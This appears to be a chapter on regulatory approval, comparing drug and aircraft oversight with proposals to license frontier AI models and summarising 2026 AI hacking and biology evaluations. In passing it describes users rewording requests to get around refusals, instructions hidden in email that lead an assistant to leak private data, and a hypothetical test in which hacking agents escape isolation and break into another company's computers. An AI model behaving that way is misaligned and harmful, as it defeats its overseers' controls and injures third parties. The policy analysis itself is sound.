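Whether a condition is better than refusal depends on how much harm it prevents. Suppose society will gain 100 units of value from a new product if it is safe and lose 2,000 if it is unsafe. The product has a 10% chance of being unsafe. Approving it for everyone has an expected value of 90% of 100 minus 10% of 2,000, or −110. Refusing it has a value of 0, so a regulator with only those two options would refuse.

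Now suppose the regulator can start with a pilot, which gives the product to 5% of its eventual users. The pilot detects an unsafe product 80% of the time, and running it uses up a tenth of the gain from a safe one. A safe product is then worth 90. If the product is unsafe and the pilot detects this, the regulator stops it after losing 5% of 2,000, or 100. If the pilot misses the danger, the regulator approves the product and society loses the full 2,000. The average loss from an unsafe product is therefore

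$$0.8 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 2{,}000 = 480$$

and the pilot is worth 90% of 90 minus 10% of 480, or 33.

| Choice | If safe (90%) | If unsafe (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full approval | 100 | −2,000 | −110 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pilot that contains the harm | 90 | −480 on average | 33 |
| Pilot that cannot contain the harm | 90 | −2,000 | −119 |

In the last row, the product's harm spreads beyond the pilot, as an infection or an introduced insect might. Detecting the danger then doesn't help, because society loses the full 2,000 anyway. The pilot is worth −119, which is worse than full approval because the pilot also costs something to run. Refusal is the best choice. If the regulator is unsure whether the harm would spread, the pilot beats refusal only if the chance of spread is below about 22%.

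These figures are for a pilot that never flags a safe product as harmful and has no other benefit, such as showing the maker how to improve the design. If the pilot wrongly flagged a tenth of safe products, its value would fall from 33 to about 25.

The chance of detection also depends on how many people take part in the pilot. Suppose there will be 100,000 users, and the danger is an injury that affects one in 3,000 and is so unusual that a single case would reveal it. A 5% pilot has 5,000 users and an 81% chance of producing a case. A 1% pilot exposes fewer people but has only a 28% chance of producing one, so it is worth about −63. With 10% of users, the chance rises to 96% and the pilot is worth about 55. A pilot can therefore be too small, because a regulator who sees no injuries in it will then expose everyone else.

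### Safety problems found after approval

Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) counted safety withdrawals, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on an American drug label) and official safety announcements for all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. According to the abstract in katheride's *Hot Topics*, a medical library page, 71 of the drugs, or 32%, had at least one of these events during a median follow-up of 11.7 years. The first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

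A drug with a new warning may still do far more good than harm, so 32% would overstate the rate of false approvals. The FDA withdrew only three of the 222 drugs, or about 1.4%, but that figure would understate the rate because it leaves out any bad drug that the agency failed to recognize or chose to keep. Downing told Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, that the analysis could not show whether the "right number" of problems was being found.

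Events were about twice as frequent for drugs with accelerated approval, and also for drugs the FDA approved close to its legal deadline. Drugs it reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest. Deadline pressure may have led reviewers to overlook problems, but difficult applications also take longer to review, and the study cannot separate these explanations.

The number of problems found depends partly on who looks for them. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) covers 52 cancer drugs approved from 2011 to 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them, usually by adding a warning, and withdrew two for safety reasons. It acted on 12 of the 13 drugs whose confirmatory studies had to include a safety analysis, compared with 24 of the other 39. The FDA may have required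 those analyses because it already had doubts about the drugs. But if the analyses themselves led to more safety actions, the other drugs probably have problems that nobody has found.

### Gains and losses from early cancer drugs

Accelerated approval offers a rare chance to measure both kinds of mistake, because patients take the drug before the deciding trial finishes. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) studied 90 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA approved this way between 2012 and 2020. For each use, they estimated how many patients on Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, took the drug between its accelerated approval and the FDA's final decision, or the end of 2020 if that came first. They used trial results to model how long those patients would live with the drug and with the existing treatment.

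About 179,000 patients gained an estimated 76,000 years of life in total, which they would have lost if the FDA had made everyone wait for confirmation. However, three uses, all for melanoma or lung cancer, produced 68% of the gain. Forty-one of the 90 uses produced no gain, and four shortened lives. About 30,000 patients took a drug for a use that the FDA or the company later withdrew.

Naci and colleagues assumed no gain where a drug had no survival data, which may be too harsh, and did not count improvements in how patients felt. They also show why the speed of correction matters. The three breast cancer uses with evidence of longer survival reached a final decision in 16 months on average, while the three without it took 36. Many more patients therefore took the drugs that lacked this evidence. The 31,000 breast cancer patients gained an average of about 19 days of life each, at an extra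 cost to Medicare of $7.4 billion.

The FDA sometimes gives full approval to drugs that trials have not shown to have a clinical benefit. *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (American Association for Cancer Research, 2024) describes a study of 46 uses of cancer drugs that had been on the market for at least five years. Trials had shown a clinical benefit for 43% of them, but the FDA had given full approval to 63%. Companies had withdrawn 22%, and 15% were still awaiting a decision.

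Withdrawals are also slow. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* counts 31 cancer uses withdrawn in the United States by August 2025. The FDA had approved 23 of these based on trials with no comparison group, and they stayed on the market for five years on average. A late confirmatory trial is a bad sign, according to *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, which found that these trials tended to finish soonest for the most beneficial drugs.

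Accelerated approvals are easy to follow up because each one requires a further trial. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that most approvals of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades were regular approvals that extended a drug to a new use based on surrogate outcomes. Regular approval does not automatically require the manufacturer to confirm the benefit, so mistakes among those drugs are harder to find.

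### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. The agency does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets qualified employees of the manufacturer check much of the design on its behalf. Boeing's employees did most of this work on the MAX. They knew the plane better than FAA officials did, but they worked for a company that wanted it certified quickly, and the FAA depended on Boeing to tell it which parts needed closer review.

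MCAS was the software that pushed the Boeing 737 MAX's nose down after a false sensor reading. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to lift its nose in some maneuvers, which MCAS countered by adjusting the tail. Boeing at first meant MCAS to act only at high speed and move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could move the tail by 2.5 degrees based on a single sensor's reading. Several FAA officials who needed to know about this change did not learn of it. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided what training airline pilots would need.

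Boeing had rated a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". The rating depended on pilots starting to correct the problem within about four seconds. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the nose movement but not the alarms that a failed sensor would also set off. In a 2012 session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. Because of the "major" rating, the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe did not apply. That rule would have prohibited relying on one sensor.

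The first crash killed 189 people off Indonesia in October 2018. The FAA reminded pilots of the procedure for stopping the tail from moving, and Boeing began to rewrite the software. That December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency still let the planes fly while Boeing worked on the software, and in March 2019 a second one crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. China grounded the MAX the next day. The FAA grounded it two days later, after most other countries had done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

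Delegated review would have been less dangerous if the FAA had tested the assumption about pilots itself. In 2020 Congress barred the FAA from delegating the review of critical design features until the FAA has checked the maker's assumptions about how people will react. The delay after the first crash was a separate mistake, because by then the FAA knew about MCAS and had its own estimate of the risk.

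### Four false alarms among 88

Critics of precaution say that regulators often restrict things that turn out to be harmless. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) collected 88 alleged examples from the critics' writings and from interviews, then checked each against later scientific reviews. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least 67% confidence that the risk did not exist.

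Only four of the 88 passed. Hansen and Tickner explain why the others failed in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. In about a third, the risk was real, as with acid rain. In another third, including the long-term effects of mobile phones, scientists had not settled whether the risk was real. In some cases nobody had regulated anything. For example, parents worried that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine caused autism, but health agencies kept recommending it. Other cases involved a choice between two risks. Nitrites in bacon can form carcinogens but also prevent botulism, so American officials reduced the permitted amount instead of banning them.

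The four false alarms were warning labels on saccharin, slow acceptance of food irradiation, extra corn planting in 1971 against a blight that did not return, and mass vaccination in 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never came. Only the irradiation case resembles a false refusal. The government gave 40 million people a new swine flu vaccine that harmed some of them, so for the vaccine itself the mistake was closer to a false approval.

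In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected that the study counted many doubtful risks as real. For example, it sometimes treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements, and disputed statistical associations as proven causes. Such criteria would hide false alarms even if there were many.

The study shows that many favorite anecdotes about overregulation are weak, but it cannot be used to estimate the rate of false refusal. Its 88 cases came from lists of complaints, not from a sample of regulatory decisions. Its definition also excludes bans on small but real risks, where most of the serious disagreement lies. A ban that prevents one death but causes ten by keeping a useful product off the market is a false refusal in the ordinary sense, but Hansen and colleagues would not count it because the risk it addressed was real.

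### The cost of delayed drugs

A 1992 law let the FDA charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers, which sped up its decisions. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the faster access was worth up to about 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs approved under the new system and later withdrawn for safety took about 56,000 years of life, on the extreme assumption that the faster reviews caused all of that harm.

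The gap is large, but the two figures were calculated differently. Philipson and colleagues derived the gain from what people paid for the drugs and converted the money into years of life, so the estimate depends on buyers knowing what the drugs were worth. The harm figure covers only drugs that the FDA withdrew. Their result also concerns faster decisions by a larger staff, not approval on weaker evidence. Together with the figures on cancer drugs, it suggests that delay can lead to many deaths when a drug works well and do very little harm when it does not.

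In his study of the 1962 amendments, Peltzman tried to measure a different loss, from drugs that companies never introduced. Later trials cannot check his estimate, because those drugs do not exist.

### Why false refusals are harder to see

After a false approval, investigators can examine the injured people and their medical records, and test the product. After a false refusal, some patients die of the disease that the product would have treated, and nobody can tell which of them it would have saved. People also stop using the product, so evidence about it stops accumulating.

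Studies that follow only approved products miss the safe products that regulators refused. Imagine two regulators who each review 100 products, of which 90 are safe. One approves 57 safe products and three unsafe ones. The other approves 19 safe products and one unsafe one. In both cases 5% of the approved products are unsafe, so the two regulators would look equally accurate in a study of approvals. But the first refused 33 safe products and the second refused 71.

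Officials also get more blame for visible mistakes. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, complained that he could find no case in its history of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug. An official who wants to avoid a scandal will ask for another study, even when the delay is likely to kill more people than it saves.

This bias can reverse when the people who would benefit know who they are. In 1988 AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to drugs. In 2025 the agency demanded that Sarepta, the maker of Exondys 51, stop shipping a gene therapy for the same muscle disease after several patients died of liver failure. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, parents campaigned to get it back, and the agency soon allowed it again for boys who could still walk. A refusal is much less visible when the product would prevent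 a disease, because the people it would have protected do not yet know they will fall ill.

Researchers can learn something about false refusals by comparing countries, as critics of the American cyclamate ban did, or by following products that a regulator first refused and later approved. Both methods miss products that every country refuses and those whose makers give up seeking approval. Until recently it was hard to know why the FDA had turned a drug down, because the agency kept most of its rejection letters confidential and companies could describe them as they liked. It began publishing them in July 2025, starting with more than 200 letters about products it had since approved.

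## Whether AI models can be licensed like other products

Regulators learned about their mistakes from decades of decisions on drugs, aircraft and chemicals, but they have no such record for *frontier models*, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. People who want to license these models therefore usually start from an existing system, such as drug approval or aircraft certification, and much of the debate is about how well that system would work for AI.

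### The 2023 case for licensing

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early and detailed case for licensing AI models. Its 24 authors came from universities, policy institutes and companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which would need the licenses. The paper gave three reasons why rules for particular uses of AI, such as police work, would not be enough.

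One difficulty with licensing AI models is that they acquire capabilities nobody expected. Developers can predict fairly well how a model's overall error rate will fall as they train it with more computing power, but not which skills it will gain. Some skills, such as unscrambling words, seemed to appear suddenly as models grew, although researchers dispute how sudden the jumps were. Users also find new abilities after release, as when people discovered that asking a model to reason step by step produced better answers. A developer could therefore test a model honestly and still release it with a dangerous skill that the tests missed.

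Developers also cannot reliably control a model once people are using it. They train it to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wording that gets around the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email that make an AI assistant send him the user's private data. Developers often cannot tell whether a request is harmful, because the same persuasive paragraph could be used as an advertisement or as propaganda.

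AI capabilities spread quickly. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one was far cheaper, so many more people could misuse a model than could build one. In February 2023 Meta released a model called LLaMA to researchers who applied for access. Within a week, people had posted it on several websites for anyone to download.

Anderljung and colleagues proposed safety standards, reporting duties and, for the riskiest models, a license to release them widely and perhaps another to develop them. The rules for each model would depend on its assessed risk. A developer could release a model freely if severe harm was very unlikely. If the tests were inconclusive, the developer would have to watch the model closely for perhaps a year. If the model had some dangerous uses, the developer would need safeguards such as identity checks on users. If nobody could reduce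 a severe risk with enough confidence, the developer would have to keep the model off the market and consider deleting it.

They thought that licensing the models of 2023 could impose burdens out of proportion to the risk, and that governments needed better tests and more experts before requiring licenses.

### Where drug approval fits badly

Carpenter and Ezell identified the conditions that make drug approval work, then asked whether frontier AI meets them. One condition is a well-defined product. A drug is the same molecule in the trial and in the pharmacy, so researchers can combine the experiences of thousands of patients. An AI model changes when its developer revises it, when a customer trains it further on its own data, or when someone connects it to other software. Researchers may therefore learn little about one version from a report of harm caused by another.

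Drug regulators also know most of what can go wrong. They have measured liver damage for decades, for example, and know how often to expect it. The economist Frank Knight used "uncertainty" for situations in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign them probabilities. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that with AI, people cannot even list all the possible events. They compare *red-teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, with the stress tests that regulators run on financial firms, which before the 2008 crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Carpenter and Ezell also warn regulators against imposing the strictest possible rule only because someone can imagine a catastrophe that ends the world.

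The danger from an AI model can also spread before anyone applies for approval. An abandoned drug threatens almost nobody, but a thief could still get a working copy of an abandoned model by copying its *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Because the harm could cross borders, countries would need to coordinate their rules more closely than they do for medicines.

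A regulator would also struggle to see what AI developers are doing. The FDA knows who is testing new drugs because companies must register them, and insurers help keep unapproved drugs out of use. American agencies employ more than 60,000 examiners to monitor banks. AI has no comparable system, although data centers could report the largest training runs because they need so much computing power. Even the FDA has gaps in its oversight. Five years after it approved the new drugs of 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to study them further.

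These are strong reasons not to copy drug law, though some are easier to overcome than others. Legislators can improve a definition and governments can hire examiners, but legislation can't produce a complete list of the ways a model might cause harm.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of requiring approval for AI models and propose steps toward it. Governments would begin with lighter rules, such as registration and reporting, and learn from them which definitions work and who the developers are. Meanwhile, researchers would standardize their tests and pool incident reports so that results from different models could be compared. American drug law developed in this order. A 1906 law let officials act only after a drug was on sale, and Congress added stricter requirements as pharmacology and statistics improved. Countries also do not always compete to have the weakest rules.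 Europe's drug rules were once looser than America's, and many observers now consider them stricter.

The trouble with learning gradually, as Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, is that the first severe accident might be one from which nobody can recover.

### Certifying models like aircraft

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a scheme based on how the FAA certifies new types of aircraft. An imaginary Federal AI Administration would oversee each large model from design to public use, and the developer would need the agency's agreement to move from one phase to the next.

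The developer would first report how much computing power it planned to use. Only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold taken from a 2023 executive order, would need certification, and no model had reached it when the scheme appeared. The developer would then apply for permission to train, describing the model's design and data and showing that its data center was secure against theft. It would also predict the model's scores on standard tests at several points during training. It would have good reason to predict accurately, because it would have to pay for unnecessary precautions if it predicted too high, and the agency might pause the training if it predicted too low.

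During training, the agency and the developer would write a Certification Basis, a list of everything the developer had to demonstrate before release. They would also plan experiments for each item. If the model passed, the agency would issue a card stating how the developer could offer the model and which safeguards had to stay in place.

The scheme's best feature is that applicants would know what they had to prove before running the experiments, unlike the e-cigarette makers Triton and Vapetasia. Its weakness is that, as *Certified Safe* concedes, nobody yet has a complete list for AI or reliable experiments to go with it. The FAA can write its list because it has decades of accidents to learn from. The paper also makes aircraft certification look better than it is by citing only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, a figure that leaves out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes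 because they happened abroad.

### Reviewing applications instead of models

The AI Now Institute thinks FDA-style review works best for finished applications, such as software that advises doctors, because a regulator can test whether they achieve their purpose. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, and nobody can list all its uses in advance. For these models, the institute would at least require documentation, including a description of the training data, and it suggests learning from how financial regulators handle risks to a whole system. It takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency.

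It would also require developers to prove that their products work, because a regulator cannot weigh harm against a benefit that nobody has measured. That makes sense for software that ranks job applicants, since the employer chooses it and the applicants suffer from its mistakes. There is less reason to require proof for a model that writes computer code, because the buyer can run the code to check whether it works. If Peltzman was right about the 1962 amendments, proof of effectiveness was also the expensive part of drug law.

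Reviewing AI applications would miss some of the worst dangers, because a criminal can ask a general-purpose model for help breaking into a computer without using an approved application. A government worried about both criminal misuse and harm from medical software would have to review the software under medical rules and separately control the most capable models.

### What the license would cover

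A license has to name what it permits, and for an AI model there are at least three candidates.

If a license covers the model's weights, the regulator has to assess what someone could do with the bare model, which is what a thief would have. *Certified Safe* takes roughly this approach, since its scheme regulates the model and not the systems people build with it. But if the regulator looks only at the weights, a developer gets no credit for good safeguards around the model.

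If a license covers a *version*, meaning a release with its own name and date, testers and regulators can be sure they are discussing the same thing. However, a developer could keep the name while changing the model's standing instructions or removing a filter.

If a license covers the *model with its safeguards*, the regulator can allow a dangerous capability as long as the residual risk is acceptable, much as the FDA allowed thalidomide in 1998 under strict controls. The safeguards then matter as much as the model. If 200 criminals a year would succeed only with an unprotected model's help, safeguards that stop 95% of them leave ten successful crimes, and safeguards that stop 90% leave 20. A slight weakening of the safeguards therefore doubles the harm, and a thief who takes the weights can run the model without them.

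The most sensible approach is probably to require two licenses, one to hold a model's weights and another to offer a service that uses them. The holder would have to keep the weights secure, and the service provider would have to maintain the safeguards. US rules on dangerous germs and toxins, which Anderljung and colleagues cite as a precedent, require most people who merely possess these materials to register and accept inspections.

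Legislators also have to decide which models need a license. A threshold based on computing power is simple, and developers can apply it before training starts. But it becomes less strict as training methods improve. If the computing power needed to reach a given capability halved every year, after three years a model trained with just under 10²⁶ operations would be as capable as one that had originally needed eight times as much. Anderljung and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold over time to compensate. The AI Now Institute objects that a model's size is a poor guide to its risk, because the risk depends on where people use it.

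### Changes that need a new review

Developers revise their models often, so requiring approval for every change would do harm by delaying safety fixes. A developer that learns of a new way around its filters should be able to fix the problem the same day and tell the regulator afterward. Anderljung and colleagues suggest a brief reassessment about every three months and another before any large update, but they do not define "large".

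A regulator could require a new review for the kinds of change to a model that tend to increase risk, such as substantial further training, new tools like the ability to run programs, weaker safeguards, and access for many more people. It should compare each change with the last version it fully reviewed. If it compared each version only with the one before, small increases in risk could add up unnoticed, as they can with medical devices. For example, if a review were required only when an update raised risk by at least 5%, a developer could double the risk without a review by making 24 updates that each raised it by 3%.

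The developer should not be the only judge of which changes are minor, either, as Boeing's changes to the 737 MAX's MCAS software showed.

A model can also become more dangerous even if its developer changes nothing, because someone else may find a better way to prompt it or write software that lets it carry out longer tasks. The regulator therefore needs the power to reopen a license when new evidence appears.

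### When the developer must ask

A government could require permission at any of several stages, and the regulator would know more at each later one.

| Permission needed before | What the regulator can judge | Harm it may prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Security and forecasts of capability | Theft, accidents during training | Nobody yet knows what the model can do |
| Internal use and testing | Early results and the isolation of test systems | Accidents inside the company | Violations are hard to detect |
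| Limited access | Tests of the model with its safeguards | Misuse by the first customers | A few users may not reveal rare problems |
| General release | All of this, plus experience with early users | Widespread misuse | Too late for theft or earlier accidents |

A rule modeled on the one for drug sales would put the main decision just before general release, too late to prevent accidents during testing. Suppose a developer tests the hacking skills of AI *agents*, programs in which a model acts on a computer by itself. The agents are supposed to be isolated, but they find a way onto the internet and break into another company's computers.

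In this example, no customer has misused a product, and the developer has not yet asked for permission to release one. A rule that applied only to released models would not cover the test. The victim might also notice the break-in before the developer realized its own agents were responsible. A regulator that relied on developers to report accidents would not learn of the break-in before the developer did.

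Testing an AI model for dangerous skills can itself cause harm, which is a particular problem for approval regulation because the regulator requires the tests. The regulator would also have to set conditions for them, such as a properly isolated network and someone able to stop the agents quickly. Congress made a similar correction to drug law in 1962, when it tightened the exemption for drugs under investigation.

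Anderljung and colleagues argued that a license for release might not be enough, because companies use models internally before releasing them and thieves can steal them. They compared a development license to the special certificate that an experimental aircraft needs before it can fly. *Certified Safe* also calls for permission before training, but suggests that a government might begin by requiring approval before release and add the training requirement once models are more attractive to thieves. That order looks wrong for containment, since developers test models for dangerous skills before they have a product to sell.

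Even an early license might not prevent such a break-in, because an inspector might trust the same faulty isolation that the developer trusted. Requiring permission early could also slow research, including research on safety, and *Certified Safe* warns that a company could secretly use an unapproved model internally. These are reasons to keep the early requirements short and limited to security and containment. The regulator cannot sensibly judge a model's benefits at that stage.

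### Open weights and withdrawal

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. This makes AI cheaper and lets outside researchers study the models, and Anderljung and colleagues call it potentially an important public good. But withdrawing a model later is largely ineffective once its weights are public, because people who have downloaded them can run the model privately and train it to stop refusing harmful requests. A developer that runs a model only on its own computers can still add a safeguard or switch the model off for everyone.

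A regulator could still order the developer and the main download sites to remove a model's weights. Law-abiding companies would probably stop using the model, but criminals would keep their copies. The Elixir Sulfanilamide that inspectors missed in 1937 couldn't be used to make more, whereas a single copy of a model's weights can supply any number of people.

Publishing a model's weights is therefore like the earlier example of a pilot whose harm spreads beyond its first users, where refusal was the better choice. A regulator could reasonably let a developer offer a model through its own service but refuse to let it publish the weights, or ask it to wait until people had used the service for some months.

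A regulator need not refuse every open release. The largest models need expensive hardware, which limits who can run them. If the weights of an equally capable model are already available, releasing another set adds little risk. The case for refusal is strongest for the first open model with a dangerous capability, but that is also when the regulator has the least experience to draw on.

### The objections of 2026

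Critics of licensing in 2026, including some at three Washington think tanks (the Center for Data Innovation, the Cato Institute and the American Enterprise Institute), have made several objections.

One objection to licensing AI models is that they are not drugs, and Carpenter and Ezell explain why the difference matters. It is a good argument against requiring clinical trials for a chatbot, but a weaker one against entry control in general, which also covers reactors, aircraft and exports. A requirement to isolate hacking tests from the internet, for example, does not depend on models being like drugs.

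Another objection is that licensing becomes political. Officials could favor a friendly company, or withhold a license until a model gave answers they liked. Anderljung and colleagues listed abuse of government power among the dangers of their own proposal. Companies might also gain influence over the regulator. The AI Now Institute cites an estimate that industry fees fund 65% of the FDA's work. An AI regulator might also have to run its tests on computers rented from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which sell AI too.

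Legislators can reduce this danger by limiting refusals to a short list of physical and security harms and by requiring written reasons that a court can review. These safeguards would help most against an official who objected to a model's opinions, and less when the evidence was secret or the forecast highly technical, because judges usually defer to regulators on such matters.

Critics also object that delaying a model's release harms security and competitiveness. A model that can find flaws in software helps defenders as well as attackers, so keeping it from defenders leaves some flaws unrepaired. Delay is also more damaging in AI than in medicine. A three-month review takes up a quarter of the useful life of a model that competitors will overtake in a year, but only about 2% of the life of a drug with 12 years of patent protection left.

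Whether a review is worth the delay depends on how much risk it removes. Suppose a model would bring society $4 billion a year, so a three-month delay costs $1 billion, and the accident regulators fear would cost $100 billion. The review is then worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of that accident by more than one percentage point. Regulators could shorten the delay by reviewing a model while the developer trains it, as *Certified Safe* proposes, and could let trusted defenders use it first. But nobody can say with much confidence whether a review would achieve that one-point reduction.

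The last objection is that people will use foreign models instead. If criminals can download an equally capable foreign model, refusing to license an American one protects almost nobody and drives customers away from American companies. Anderljung and colleagues reply that a country can apply its rules to any model offered to people there, wherever its developer is based, and that foreign companies will often comply to keep access to the market. This reply holds for companies that want paying customers, but not for weights that anyone can download.

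A refusal can still be useful if foreign developers are some months behind, because defenders can use the time to repair their software. The objection is also weak against rules for testing, because if an American developer's agents broke into another company's computers during a test, the break-in would be just as harmful even if a foreign model existed.

### Which reasons for entry control apply

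Shavell argues against relying on liability alone partly because a firm may be unable to pay for all the harm it causes, and this reason clearly applies to AI models. A large developer could pay for an ordinary accident, but no company could pay for a catastrophe. Many of the likely victims have also never bought or used the model, so a warning to customers would not protect them.

The argument from irreversible harm is strong for models whose weights have been published or stolen. It is weaker for a model that stays on its developer's computers, because the developer can withdraw it, though usually after some harm has occurred. Buyers' lack of information is a stronger reason to review medical or hiring software than general-purpose models, whose users can often judge the results themselves.

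People disagree more about whether requiring permission would make developers investigate their products better. A company that cannot sell a model without evidence of its safety has a reason to look for dangers, but it may look mainly for the ones on the regulator's list. Developers also know far more than officials about how their models work, which in Shavell's comparison favors leaving precautions to them. But governments know more about some threats, such as what foreign spies are trying to steal.

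The main dispute is over how well tests can predict which models are dangerous, because the case for requiring a license before release depends on distinguishing those models from acceptable ones. Such tests matter much less to the case for secure storage and isolated testing, which are worthwhile even when nobody knows what a model can do.

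## Predicting harm from an AI model before release

Several things have to happen before an AI model harms anyone, and most tests cover only one of them. For misuse to cause harm, the model must have a dangerous capability, a malicious user must get access to the model, the safeguards must fail, and the model's help must lead to damage that would not have happened otherwise. When a model causes harm on its own, no malicious user is needed, but the model must have a tendency to act wrongly.

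Suppose 1,000 criminals a year try to use a new model for hacking. One in five would succeed with its unrestricted help but not without it. The safeguards fail against 5% of those, and each success costs the victims $10 million. That makes ten successes and $100 million of expected harm a year. If each of the last three estimates could be three times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from about $4 million to $2.7 billion. The errors would usually partly cancel, but a regulator cannot count on that if the same optimistic people made all three estimates.

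### What the models can do

The best public evidence on dangerous capabilities concerns hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks for a model to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small company with weak defenses. Taking it over requires 32 steps and would take a human professional about 20 hours. In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview on this range. According to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*, the model finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version finished 6 of 10, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3. The later version of Mythos also took over a simulated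 industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done.

Ten attempts per model are too few to rank models this close together. If two equally capable models succeeded nine times in total, one would beat the other by three or more successes by chance over a third of the time. AISI also stopped each attempt at 100 million *tokens* (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and success rates were still rising at that limit. The results are good evidence of the minimum these models can do.

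AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger defenses and no planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded (Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% on this range.

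Zero Energy was still easier to break into than a well-run company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and one standard Windows protection was off. A mistake in the setup also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

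Results from other tests of GPT-6 Astra differ somewhat on its limits. Irregular, a security firm, set it challenges on real software and hardware. The model solved 39% of those rated hard, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category (Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the company's own experts gave the model a widely used browser to attack and no advice. It found previously unknown flaws and had a working attack after 29 hours, though on a version that lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official version took another 12 hours. OpenAI rated the model "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework.

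### Who gets access

A developer can choose who uses its model, but criminals may be able to download another model that is nearly as good. AISI found that two recent models with published weights performed about as well at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If that pattern holds, restricting access to a leading model gives defenders roughly half a year. That time is much more useful to a software company that can repair its products within weeks than to a hospital that replaces its computers every ten years.

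### The novice trial

In biology, people worry that a model could give a beginner the practical skills to produce a dangerous virus. Models do very well on written tests of such skills. On one test of troubleshooting virology experiments, 36 experts averaged 22% and GPT-6 Astra scored 56%, according to OpenAI. But these tests don't measure how well a model can help someone do the laboratory work.

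Hong and colleagues (2026) studied that difference in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use AI models or to rely on the internet alone. Over the summer of 2025, the novices attempted a set of laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

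The result is reassuring about the models of that time, because the trial would have shown a difference if they had made the work easy for beginners. It is weak evidence against a smaller effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have missed the difference about seven times in ten. The AI group also did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect.

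Two months before the trial appeared, a British government press release said that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work "that would previously have been out of reach" (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). Both findings could be right if AI helps more with single tasks than with long sequences of tasks.

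A bigger problem is that the novices used models from mid-2025, more than a year older than GPT-6 Astra. No comparable trial of a 2026 model had appeared by October 2026. As a precaution, OpenAI treats its model as able to give novices meaningful help, but says that further laboratory studies might change that assessment.

### How a model behaves

Predicting harm from a model's own conduct requires evidence about what it will do without being asked. Capability evaluations don't provide this because they test what a model can do on request. Results from tests of unrequested behavior have so far depended heavily on the situation that testers invent.

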